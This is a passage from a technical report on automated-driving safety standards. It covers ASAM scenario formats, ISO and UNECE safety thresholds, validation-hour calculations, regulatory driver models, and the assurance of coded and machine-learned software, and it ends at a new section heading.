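The group matched the main ways of testing with the places where tests can run. The places range from a model of one function on a PC, through finished software and real control units connected to a simulator, to whole cars on test benches, proving grounds and public roads. The group then worked through eight combinations, noting what each requires and, for several, which standards apply. For a drive on public roads, for example, it lists OTX, an ISO language for test sequences, and MDF, ASAM's format for recorded measurements. OpenDRIVE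 and OpenSCENARIO are optional there because a test team cannot control the traffic on a public road. On a proving ground, a control centre reads the OpenSCENARIO file and translates it into ISO 22133 protocol messages that steer the dummy vehicles.

The most important gap the group found was between the scenario and the test case. A scenario describes how traffic unfolds, while a test case adds the preconditions, inputs and expected result. In the motorway example, the test case might make the radar fail just as the other car crosses the lane marking, and require that the cars never come within one second of a collision. The test software then needs a signal from the scenario when the car reaches the marking. The group found that the links between scenarios and test cases were partly tool-specific and proprietary, so companies could not transfer them.

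Varying the parameters of a test raises the same problem. OpenSCENARIO could vary the other car's speed, but the timing of the radar fault belongs to the test case, and a thorough test has to vary both together. The group concluded that the existing method was insufficient. ASAM's existing format for exchanging test cases, ATX, had no features for tests that use scenarios, and its latest release was from 2018.

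An OpenSCENARIO file can specify accelerations that a simulated car can reach but a dummy on a proving ground cannot. The file does not contain the dummy's limits, which ISO 22133 supplies in a separate file. The group judged OpenSCENARIO promising for proving grounds but wanted further investigation. It also sketched a data model that connects requirements, scenarios, recordings and results, so that a test house could check how a company reached its conclusions. The group said it had not sufficiently covered traceability, the ability to follow a result back to the requirement behind it.

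The group gave little attention to security testing because it concentrated on safety arguments and vehicle approval. It says it left aside fuzzing (feeding a system malformed data), penetration testing and tests derived from threat analysis. Its programme therefore does little to help a company show, as UN Regulation 155 requires, that it has tested its defences against attack.

The report describes its combination of tests as sufficient for release and approval. It supports this with worked examples that explain the procedure well, but gives no results from a vehicle that completed the whole programme, so the claim is best read as the judgement of experienced practitioners.

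The group made three main recommendations. ASAM should set up a working group to specify the interface between scenarios and test cases, while keeping the two subjects in separate standards. It should look more deeply into test data management, starting with an extension of ODS, its standard for storing test data. The group also called for worldwide coordination. It saw no sign that the number of standards and research projects was falling, and it questioned how long "this uncontrolled spread" could be accepted.

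ASAM has acted on the first two. According to ASAM, a follow-up project on a test specification standard released its concept in July 2024. The current project uses adaptive cruise control as an example to work out how the standards fit together. ASAM also lists subgroups on the test specification language and on a trial data model for ODS, and another group is extending OTX to describe tests. The interface that the study group put first is thus still in development more than four years after the report.

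### Choice of scenarios, pass marks and accuracy

A company can follow every ASAM format and still test the wrong things. In the motorway example, the engineer chose speeds from 60 to 90 km/h. Someone could drop 60 km/h, the hardest case, and report that the car passed every test without violating the format. Engineers have to choose scenarios on some other basis, such as a hazard analysis under ISO 21448 or a regulation. OpenODD, ASAM's project for describing operational design domains in machine-readable form, could help them check that their tests match the conditions a system is meant for.

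The formats do not set pass criteria either. OpenSCENARIO 2.0 can express a check, such as a minimum gap of ten metres, but the test's author has to set the limit. In ASAM's *Workflows for auditors/regulators*, an official starts from the regulation, defines what the product must be able to do, turns that into a scenario with every parameter fixed, runs it and checks the result. Leaving the limits out makes sense for an organisation with customers in many countries, since built-in limits would tie the format to one regulator and force a new release whenever the law changed.

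Accuracy matters more because it affects ASAM's own argument. ASAM (2026) acknowledges that different simulators may give different results, however clear the description. If one simulator overestimates the grip of wet asphalt, the car may stop in time in the hardest cut-in on that simulator but crash on another. An assessor with the company's files can repeat the test but may get a different result, and can't tell from the files which simulator is closer to reality. ASAM has started an initiative called Quantifying Simulation Quality, which featured in a talk at Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *ASAM OpenX next level* (2026). Deciding whether simulated results can count as evidence is part of validation.

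### Incompatible implementations

The main practical objection to ASAM's approach is that tools often read the formats differently or cannot read them at all. ASAM's own *Proposal Workshop* on checking file quality says that interoperability problems persist because the standards contain ambiguities and tools implement them to varying degrees.

OpenSCENARIO 2.x has the larger problem. Gamage and Gamage report that ScenarioRunner, a widely used program for running scenarios in CARLA, has historically supported only part of the language, and that some older interpreters produce syntax errors on the standard's own library files. They wrote a new compiler for version 2.1 and demonstrated it with the lorry scenario, so these problems can be overcome. Other research teams have taken different approaches, including one that uses a logic solver for the planning. Two tools could therefore generate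 different traffic from the same abstract scenario.

Tests in established formats can also be hard to reuse. Researchers had to build a converter, described in *OpenCat* (2025), to use OpenDRIVE test roads in a simulator with a different road format. They suspected that ties between tests, simulators and driving models were limiting the reuse of published test collections.

ASAM also has two incompatible versions of OpenSCENARIO. In July 2022 it planned to merge them by the end of 2024 into one language that could express everything in both. It later gave up the plan and, as ASAM's *Backward compatibility* explains, renamed them OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenSCENARIO DSL (for "domain-specific language") to prevent confusion. According to eMove360, ASAM dropped the merger because simulation was changing fast and requirements partly diverged. ASAM (2026) now encourages the two projects to stay aligned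 but does not require it.

The split makes technical sense because XML suits tests that must run identically each time, while DSL suits searching thousands of variations for unexpected failures. But a company that needs both must maintain two sets of tools, and a company with a large library of XML scenarios can no longer expect a common successor to the two formats.

In December 2024, ASAM (2024) launched the Quality Checker, open-source software to address ambiguous or faulty files, with rules for OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO XML. It can catch errors such as a gap between two lanes that should meet. However, users decide which checks to apply, and a correct file does not guarantee that two simulators will behave alike. In the hardest motorway cut-in, the distance between the vehicles shrinks by 11 metres per second. A simulator that checks this distance only ten times a second could start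 the lane change with as little as 18.9 metres left instead of 20. A company that hands over its scenario files therefore also needs to state the simulator, version and settings it used.

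## How safe is safe enough

ISO and UNECE set safety thresholds, in four different wordings. ASAM's formats can describe a cut-in precisely, but they do not specify whether the automated car is allowed to crash in it. SAE J3016 sets no threshold either, because it only defines who does which part of the driving.

| Document | Threshold | Standard of comparison | Figures in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
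| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Absence of unreasonable risk | What society accepts, as the manufacturer interprets it | No overall figure |
| ISO/TR 4804 (withdrawn) | Positive risk balance, beside the avoidance of unreasonable risk | Average human drivers | No overall figure |
| ISO 34502 | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | A skilled and attentive driver | Depends on the driver model |
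| UN Regulation 157 | At least the level of a competent and careful human driver | A model driver, for some situations | Yes, for a few manoeuvres |
| UN Regulation 185 | The same level, and no unreasonable risk | A careful driver, as the manufacturer explains the idea | No driver model |
| SAE J3016 and ASAM's formats | None | None | None |

ISO 26262 and UN Regulation 157 give the term "unreasonable risk" different meanings. ISO 26262 ties it to society's moral concepts, while Regulation 157 defines it as a higher overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A motorway system that crashed less often than the average driver but more often than a careful one would have a positive risk balance, yet its risk would be unreasonable under Regulation 157.

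### Average drivers and careful drivers

A positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less total harm than human driving. The human average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so the bar is lower than it may sound. The total can also hide an increase in harm to one group. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, 10 of them pedestrians, and automated cars covering the same distance injure 60, 20 of them pedestrians. The balance is positive, but twice as many pedestrians are seriously injured.

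The original text of UN Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to show that the system does not raise the overall risk compared with manual driving, and then to show the same for each safety-relevant scenario. The comparison is with manual driving in general, without the word "careful". ISO 21448 similarly requires that engineers also know of no scenario that puts particular road users at unreasonable risk.

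The result also depends on which human driving the maker uses as the benchmark. According to figures in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, the average distance driven between fatal crashes is almost three times as long on German motorways as in the United States, so a motorway feature would have a much less demanding target if the maker used the American average.

Regulation 185 uses a careful driver as the benchmark instead of an average one, but leaves the details to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the phrase, in which the careful driver is a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account, and no single approach would be preferred. A British paper of May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes two approaches.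 A company can compare its system with a model of a reference driver, or define the behaviour expected of a careful driver and check the system against that.

### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 has manufacturers set their own thresholds, called acceptance criteria. Engineers first ask whether a hazardous event could hurt anyone and whether people could generally control it. If it could cause harm and people could not generally control it, the engineers must write an acceptance criterion. Otherwise they document the evidence and stop. The standard uses no ASIL grades at this step and leaves out exposure. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), which examines this process, calls the omission of exposure a regression from ISO 26262 because ISO gives no reason for it.

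A criterion can be a number or a description. ISO 21448 accepts several rationales for numerical criteria:

- a positive risk balance;
- GAMAB, a French abbreviation for the rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces;
- ALARP, which means reducing risk as low as is reasonably practicable;
- minimal endogenous mortality, under which a new technology may add only a little to the death rate people already face from natural causes.

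These can lead to very different numbers, and the standard does not choose between them. Its clauses on evaluating risk and planning validation do not require a number. Aviation guidelines are firmer. Putze and colleagues cite a limit of one failure with catastrophic results per billion flight hours.

The criterion has some legal weight despite this freedom. Regulation 157 requires assessors of a manufacturer's file to be competent in both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, German rules on driverless vehicles go further and accept compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

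### The zero-event calculation

A numerical criterion limits how often harm may occur. Engineers then need a validation target, the amount of evidence that would justify believing the criterion is met, such as a number of hours driven without a particular event.

If events occur independently and at a constant average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none in a given time is e^(−rate × hours). The team wants so many hours that a system worse than the target would be unlikely to get through them without an event. Setting that probability to 1 minus the desired confidence and solving for the time gives

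hours = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event per 10 million hours, the team needs about 30 million hours with no event (−ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, multiplied by 10 million). A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 34 years to drive that many hours.

The formula is simple because it assumes a lot:

- The rate stays constant, although fog, darkness and unfamiliar roads all change it.
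- Events are independent. Cars with identical software may all fail at the same confusing junction.
- The test hours resemble customers' driving, with the same mix of roads and weather.
- The system stays the same throughout, so a software update raises the question of how many earlier hours still count.
- Somebody notices every event, which is easy for a crash but much harder for a pedestrian the car failed to see and happened to miss.

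The 30-million-hour figure also assumes that no event occurs. If one does, the team needs about 47 million hours in total to support the same claim. A system that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of driving 30 million hours without an event, and one that is ten times better still has about a one-in-four chance of failing the test.

### Turning injuries into behaviours

Nobody will drive 30 million hours before launch, so an annex to ISO 21448 shows how to test for something more frequent than an injury. It starts from the acceptable rate of harm and works back to the behaviour that causes it:

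acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that the situation is dangerous × chance that nobody prevents the crash × chance that the crash does this much harm

A car that sometimes brakes hard for no reason might have to meet a criterion of one serious injury per 10 million hours. In this example, with invented figures, another vehicle is close behind in 5% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 2% of those, and 10% of the resulting crashes cause serious injury. Together, these rates give one serious injury per 10,000 needless braking events, so the car may brake needlessly once per 1,000 hours. The zero-event formula then gives a validation target of about 3,000 hours, a ten-thousandth of the original figure. A few cars could reach this target in a couple of months.

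Putze and colleagues find three faults in the annex. The first, a technical one, is that some of the probabilities lack necessary conditions. For example, the probability of injury depends on the behaviour and the situation as well as on whether anyone reacted.

The second is that the annex links one behaviour to one harm, when several behaviours can lead to the same injury. In the paper's example, an automated car follows a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The car might keep too short a distance because it cannot judge the load, or it might swerve badly when the ice falls. Both could end with the ice hitting the car, so both must share the allowance for that injury. If needless braking may use only a quarter of the allowance in the earlier example, its target rises from 3,000 to 12,000 hours.

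The third fault matters most for automated driving. The annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they depend on the system. A feature that works only in traffic jams nearly always has a vehicle close behind. Raising the 5% to 100% and changing nothing else makes the target 60,000 hours. Crashes in a jam would probably be milder, which would have the opposite effect, and the maker would have to measure that as well. Putze and colleagues propose adding up the contributions of every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event. This gives an upper limit on the risk from those combinations only.

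This approach saves test hours but moves most of the work from driving to justifying the probabilities. Small errors in each probability can together change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### The cut-in rule in Regulation 157

For a few manoeuvres, UNECE fixed the threshold itself. The original Regulation 157, for motorway jams at up to 60 km/h, has a rule for a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The automated car must avoid a crash if

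time to collision > (difference in speed) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The rule describes a car that does nothing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at a steady 6 metres per second squared. Slowing by a speed v at that rate closes the gap by v²/(2 × 6), and dividing that distance by v gives the first term of the formula, v/(2 × 6).

At a speed difference of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the first term is 0.69 seconds and the threshold is 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres.

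| Difference in speed | Threshold | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |

Timing starts when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies only if that vehicle holds a constant speed below the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by that point.

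If a car travelling at 60 km/h meets a vehicle that cuts in 10 metres ahead at 30 km/h, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds and the car must avoid a crash. At 8 metres, the time is 0.96 seconds and the rule does not require the car to avoid the crash, but the system still may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

Germany presented the reasoning for the cut-in requirements to the UN working party in February 2020. The open items discussed there included the terms of the formula, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020).

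### The model drivers

Where Regulation 157 has no specific rule, the system must limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex describes such a driver in numbers, which manufacturers and authorities may use as guidance.

| Step | Value | Basis given in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the cut-in | The other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | Japanese research |
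| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | Japanese driving-simulator data |
| Starting to brake | A further 0.75 s | Common data in Japan |
| Reaching full braking | 0.6 s, to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | Experiments by NHTSA and Japan |
| Seeing danger ahead | Time to collision of 2 s or less | UN guidelines on warning signals |

This driver reacts much more slowly than the car in the formula but notices the cut-in earlier and brakes harder. Whether the formula or the driver model is stricter depends on how fast the other vehicle moves sideways. At a speed difference of 30 km/h, the model driver needs to notice the cut-in about 1.99 seconds before impact to avoid a crash. If the other vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and moves across at 1 metre per second, its tyre reaches the point where the formula applies 0.78 seconds after the driver notices the cut-in. The driver can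 then avoid a crash only if at least 1.21 seconds remain before impact. The formula is stricter in this case because it requires the system to avoid a crash from 1.04 seconds. At half that sideways speed, the driver has 1.55 seconds' notice and needs only 0.44 seconds at the same point, so the driver model is stricter.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later added a second model to the regulation, the Fuzzy Safety Model. It predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will conflict, rather than waiting for a fixed threshold, and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the car is driving less defensively than it should, and the other whether a crash is imminent. While only the first score is above zero, the model brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s². When the second rises, it can brake at up to 6 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial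 Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which implements the model, lists its other values, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a minimum gap of 2 metres at standstill.

Other reference drivers exist. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses four: one based on the cut-in formula, the two models from the annex, and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances, which brakes as soon as the car is too close both lengthwise and sideways. The paper uses several models because the way engineers describe a scenario affects different systems differently. The same caution applies to a pass mark derived from any one model.

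### Tests of the models against real drivers

Mattas and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre ran both annex models on drone recordings of ordinary motorway traffic. Their fuzzy model often braked for vehicles that never left their own lane. Hardly anything dangerous happens in ordinary traffic, though, so the recordings are of little use for judging how the models perform in emergencies.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the models on near-crashes instead. They used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. From 685 cut-in events, they and an earlier project selected 38 in which the driver avoided a crash by braking. They reconstructed the other vehicle's path from video, removed the human driver's reaction, and had each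 model control the car from that point. When the car did not react, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model (fixed reaction time) | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the driver or model reacted | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical (median) start of braking | | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Braked while the other vehicle was still fully in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

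The first model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 cases. All three of its crashes involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly. The model waits until a vehicle leaves the middle of its lane and then takes 1.15 seconds to react, whether the vehicle is drifting or swerving. The fuzzy model sometimes brakes too early. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away.

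If a regulator's driver model reacts too slowly, a system can match it and still crash where an ordinary driver would not. An overcautious model may class a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it, because the model had already slowed for a small wobble that a person would have ignored. The system then has to be better than a careful driver to pass, which may be desirable but is not what the regulation requires.

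The sample consists of near-crashes, so the human drivers' perfect record partly results from how the events were selected. Olleja and colleagues argue that leaving out crashes changes little, because only three of the 685 original events were crashes. They also excluded distracted drivers, which favours the humans. On the other hand, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. SHRP2's analysts also found near-crashes mainly by searching the recorded data for signs such as hard braking, so they would usually have missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues therefore think the sample is closer to average drivers than to careful ones. If that is right, a model of a careful driver should brake earlier than these people did, which makes the first model's delay look worse. The sample is enough to show that the first model is too slow for sudden cut-ins. But it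 contains only 38 cut-ins, all American, and none in which the driver steered away, which is not enough to choose better numbers for the model.

The manoeuvres that would reveal most about a careful driver's limits are too dangerous to stage on public roads. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) had cars change lanes in live traffic in front of another test vehicle. It used the fuzzy model to grade how demanding each manoeuvre was for an attentive driver behind, then compared the grades with how hard the real driver braked. One car cut in so sharply that the team did not try to repeat the manoeuvre, for safety reasons.

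Another weakness is that every model in the annex gives a yes-or-no answer, while real drivers vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) gives each cut-in a probability that a skilled and attentive driver would crash. It counts a cut-in as preventable if the driver's chance of avoiding the crash is above a set level, and as reasonably foreseeable if people meet such cut-ins more often than a set rate. This is more realistic, but somebody still has to choose both thresholds.

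### Fixed and argued thresholds

The argument for a fixed threshold is that everyone gets the same answer. Under Regulation 157, a test house may choose any speeds and gaps within the system's limits and calculate the pass mark from the formula, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for just a few known tests or relax the mark after a bad result.

A fixed rule covers very few situations. The cut-in formula does not apply if the other vehicle brakes as it moves over, which is common and more dangerous than a cut-in without braking. It also has no term for a wet road. Covering a city this way would take a very large number of formulas, and a mistake in any of them, such as the slow driver model, would have official backing in every country that applied it.

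Supporters of fixed thresholds can reply that the driver model is only guidance, and that the general duty to avoid preventable collisions applies whatever the model does. A stronger reply is that Olleja and colleagues could find the fault only because the regulation publishes the model's reaction times. If a company had used the same 1.15 seconds in a private acceptance criterion, probably nobody outside the company would have noticed.

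A safety threshold justified by argument can cover anything the vehicle may meet, and it can change as evidence comes in. Its weakness, as with ISO's other process standards, is that the company being judged proposes the criteria. The company can choose a lenient baseline, a favourable rationale or a description with no number, and still follow ISO 21448.

The secrecy of argued thresholds seems to be a bigger problem than their reliance on argument. A regulator could let manufacturers choose their acceptance criteria but require them to publish the figures and the reasons. Competitors and researchers could then criticise a weak criterion, as they criticised the driver model. Neither ISO 21448 nor the proposed explanation of the careful driver in Regulation 185 requires this.

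### Data that would show which threshold is stricter

Researchers could make the comparison for cut-ins by running the formula and the driver models on a large set of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes and counting how many each one requires a system to avoid. The set would need real crashes, which show where human ability ends, and cases from Europe and Japan as well as the United States. Much of the American data already exists. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of simple warning indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832. Time to collision, which the cut-in formula uses on its own, is thus a useful sign of danger, but following distance did better in these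 tests.

Comparing a positive risk balance with the careful driver is harder, because it requires a crash rate for careful drivers. Regulation 157 specifies reaction times for that driver but no crash rate. Police records include crashes but not the distance driven by sober, attentive people. Studies like SHRP2, which film the driver, could supply both, but only for minor crashes. Even if all 3,000 SHRP2 volunteers had driven 20,000 km a year for two years, their total of 120 million km would be about half the average distance between fatal crashes in the United States.

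Manufacturers would have to disclose the criteria they use under ISO 21448 before researchers could compare those criteria with human drivers' injury rates. Researchers would need each company's accepted rate of injuries by severity, per hour or per kilometre, and the roads and conditions it applies to.

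## Software requirements: code, learned components, security and updates

A programmer writing braking code needs more specific requirements than a limit of one serious injury per 10 million hours: what the code must do, how fast, and what should happen when its inputs are wrong. Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets out how to derive these requirements from a safety goal for the vehicle and how to check the finished code against them. It suits code that people write line by line. Automated driving also depends on components that learn from data, defences against attackers, and updates after sale, and the bodies have written separate documents for each.

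### What Part 6 requires

Engineers first write the software safety requirements. They then design the architecture, which divides the software into parts and defines how they interact, and finally design and code each unit, the smallest piece they can test separately. Testing goes through the same levels in reverse, checking the software at each level against what engineers specified earlier, and the whole process is called the V model. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes integration tests, which check that the parts interact as the architecture specifies, and tests of the complete software against the safety requirements.

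Each component needs its own evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) stresses that ISO 26262 goes beyond general process guidance by explicitly mandating requirements, unit verification and integration tests for the software itself.

Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists methods in tables and grades each one by ASIL, the safety grade that a requirement inherits from its safety goal. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation either way. Where methods are listed as alternatives, the company picks a suitable combination. Even highly recommended methods are not mandatory, and a company may use methods that the table doesn't list, but it must justify to an assessor why the result still satisfies the requirement.

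Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods in the 2011 edition. The methods include eight topics for coding guidelines, ten design principles such as limited use of pointers and no recursion, and eight ways to verify a unit, from reading the code with colleagues to mathematical proof. The recommendations for five of the methods show how the grades work.

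| Method (2011 edition) | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage: tests run every line | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage: tests take every branch | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC: tests show that each condition matters by itself | + | + | + | ++ |
| Graceful degradation: the software drops less important functions after a fault | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy: different software does the same job | o | o | + | ++ |

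According to *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015), the first three are meant to show how far testing has exercised the code. The 2018 edition also allows agile development, in which teams work in short cycles, but not as a reason to skip safety measures or documentation. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and now lists it as "to be revised".

### From a safety goal to a test

A driverless car has a computer that decides when to brake and a separate controller that operates the brakes. The computer sends the controller a message every 10 milliseconds. If the messages stop, the car can no longer slow for traffic. This hazard is rated S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. The chain from safety goal to test might look like this, with invented figures.

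| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car must not lose its ability to brake while the automated system is driving |
| Functional requirement | If brake messages stop arriving, the controller must stop the car by itself |
| Technical requirement | Braking must begin within 100 ms of the last good message |
| Software requirement | If no new, valid message arrives for 50 ms, the software must command braking at 4 m/s² within a further 20 ms |
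| Unit test | Leave gaps of 49, 50 and 51 ms between messages and check the output |
| Integration test | Corrupt the messages and check that the monitoring and braking units respond together |
| Test on the real controller | Unplug the cable and measure the delay |

The remaining 30 ms allow for the brake hardware. At 100 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in the full 100 ms.

The software requirement needs the word "new" because a faulty network component could keep resending the last message after the computer that sent it had failed. The repeated messages would arrive on time and pass every check for corruption. A requirement only for valid messages would miss this fault, and so would every test derived from it. Engineers therefore put a counter in each message.

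Suppose a controller must brake if a message is late, corrupted or repeated, but the programmer types "and" instead of "or", so the car brakes only when all three problems occur together. One test with no problems and one with all three would run every line and take both branches, and the faulty code would pass. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) needs four tests, one with no problems and one for each problem alone, and any of the single-problem tests would expose the mistake. This is why *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) treats branch coverage as suitable for ASIL A to C but notes that MC/DC is highly recommended at ASIL D.

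None of these tests shows whether braking at 4 m/s² in a motorway lane is a sensible response. That question belongs to validation.

### Qualifying the tools

Correct source code can still produce a faulty program if the compiler translates it incorrectly for the processor. A testing tool can also pass code that should fail. Part 8 of ISO 26262 therefore has companies assess whether an error in a software tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide one, and how likely they would be to notice the error. The answers give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3.

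A program that only draws diagrams for a presentation doesn't affect the product, so it gets level 1 and needs no qualification. A compiler does affect the product, but thorough tests of the compiled program will probably catch errors the compiler introduced, so level 1 may be enough. A code generator whose output nobody checks gets level 3. The company then has to validate the tool, examine how its maker developed it, show a record of successful use, or choose a tool built to a safety standard. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) validated an existing verification tool by running it on a set of test cases to show that it detects violations, without trying to cover everything the tool can do.

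*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) ranks tool qualification among the largest and least discussed costs of certification. A company without a qualified compiler has to do substantially more verification and repeat some of it with every software update. The programs that train the networks in learned components are also tools, and Salay and Czarnecki recommend that companies verify them and ideally qualify them.

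### Behaviour learned from data

Part 6 assumes that somebody can write down completely what a component should do, but nobody can do this for recognising a pedestrian. "Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing up" describes many pedestrians but leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden by a parked car. Engineers instead train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, but nothing guarantees that these represent the streets where the car will drive.

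The code also reveals little about how a neural network behaves, because the behaviour depends on millions of parameters set in training. The program itself is a short series of multiplications and additions, and a single image may execute every line. One test can then achieve full statement coverage while showing almost nothing about whether the network behaves correctly. A reviewer will not find mistakes by reading the parameters either.

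Test failures also mean something different for learned components. When the brake controller mishandles a 51 ms gap, a programmer can correct the code, so Part 6 treats every failed test as serious. A pedestrian detector that is right on 99.5% of 10,000 test pictures has 50 known failures, and retraining it to fix some of them may create others.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which a panel printed with the back of a car was placed in front of an automated golf cart. The cart's network often classified the panel as a bed. The printed car had a lot of white space around it, which the cars in the training pictures presumably did not. One proposed remedy was to remove "bed" from the network's possible answers. That would probably work for the cart, but it would fix only an error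 that someone had already noticed.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 methods in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, of which 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture. (The later count of 83 probably differs because it includes the eight coding topics.) The paper sorts the 34 into those that carry over to a learned component unchanged, those that need adapting and those that do not apply. About 40%, or some 14 methods, fall into the last group. Testing at boundary values carries over because it does not depend on how the component works inside. Reading through the code needs adapting. A ban on using one variable name for two things has no equivalent in a neural network.

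The share overstates the problem because it includes rules that a neural network doesn't need, such as the one on variable names. The 2018 paper by Salay and Czarnecki is more useful because it examines which verification and testing methods still apply when a specification or a readable implementation is missing. It weights each method by how strongly Part 6 recommends it.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
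|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network for recognising pedestrians has both problems, so it can reach at most the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed ways to fill the gap. A company would first have to show that it needs learning. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar or lidar, but they cannot do the same for "detect pedestrians within 10 metres". For the learned part, they would write whatever partial specification they can, for example that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, or that moving a pedestrian sideways in a picture must not change the answer. They would also write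 requirements for the data. The earlier paper recommended redundant recognisers with different training data, and programmed limits on what the learned component can choose.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 added

ISO addressed much of this in ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, and engineers first decide where ISO 26262 still applies unchanged. In the braking example, the monitor that checks for late messages stays under ISO 26262, while the pedestrian detector falls under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 also applies to the detector because it relies on a camera.

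The document describes a life cycle for the AI system that repeats as engineers learn more. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the AI's requirements come from sources including the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system may receive, and weaknesses that appear in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data, as well as monitoring of the AI while the car drives.

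A November 2024 survey by Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive standards on AI safety lagged behind general AI standards in addressing how far safety depends on data and the need to consider the whole life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared at about the same time, covers both, but the finding still fairly describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which carmakers had used until then. The survey also warns against the common shortcut of buying a general-purpose network, validating it and then training it further for a specific task. The further training changes the network's parameters, so the earlier validation no longer counts.

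According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not been done for Level 3 systems.

The pedestrian detector shows why the breakdown is difficult. If it takes ten pictures a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them, a single miss hardly matters. The chance of ten misses in a row would be one in 10^20 if misses were independent, but a pedestrian in a dark coat at night who is invisible in the first picture will probably be invisible in the next nine. The company therefore can't learn much about the risk of a crash from the error rate per picture unless it also knows how the errors cluster, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives no way to convert that error rate into a crash risk.

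Connected Automated Driving identified further gaps in 2025, including methods for tracing why an AI made a driving decision, protocols for validating the AI on the road, and clear measures of its performance in uncertain conditions. ISO has a preliminary project, ISO 25026, on the last of these.

### One model for the whole driving task

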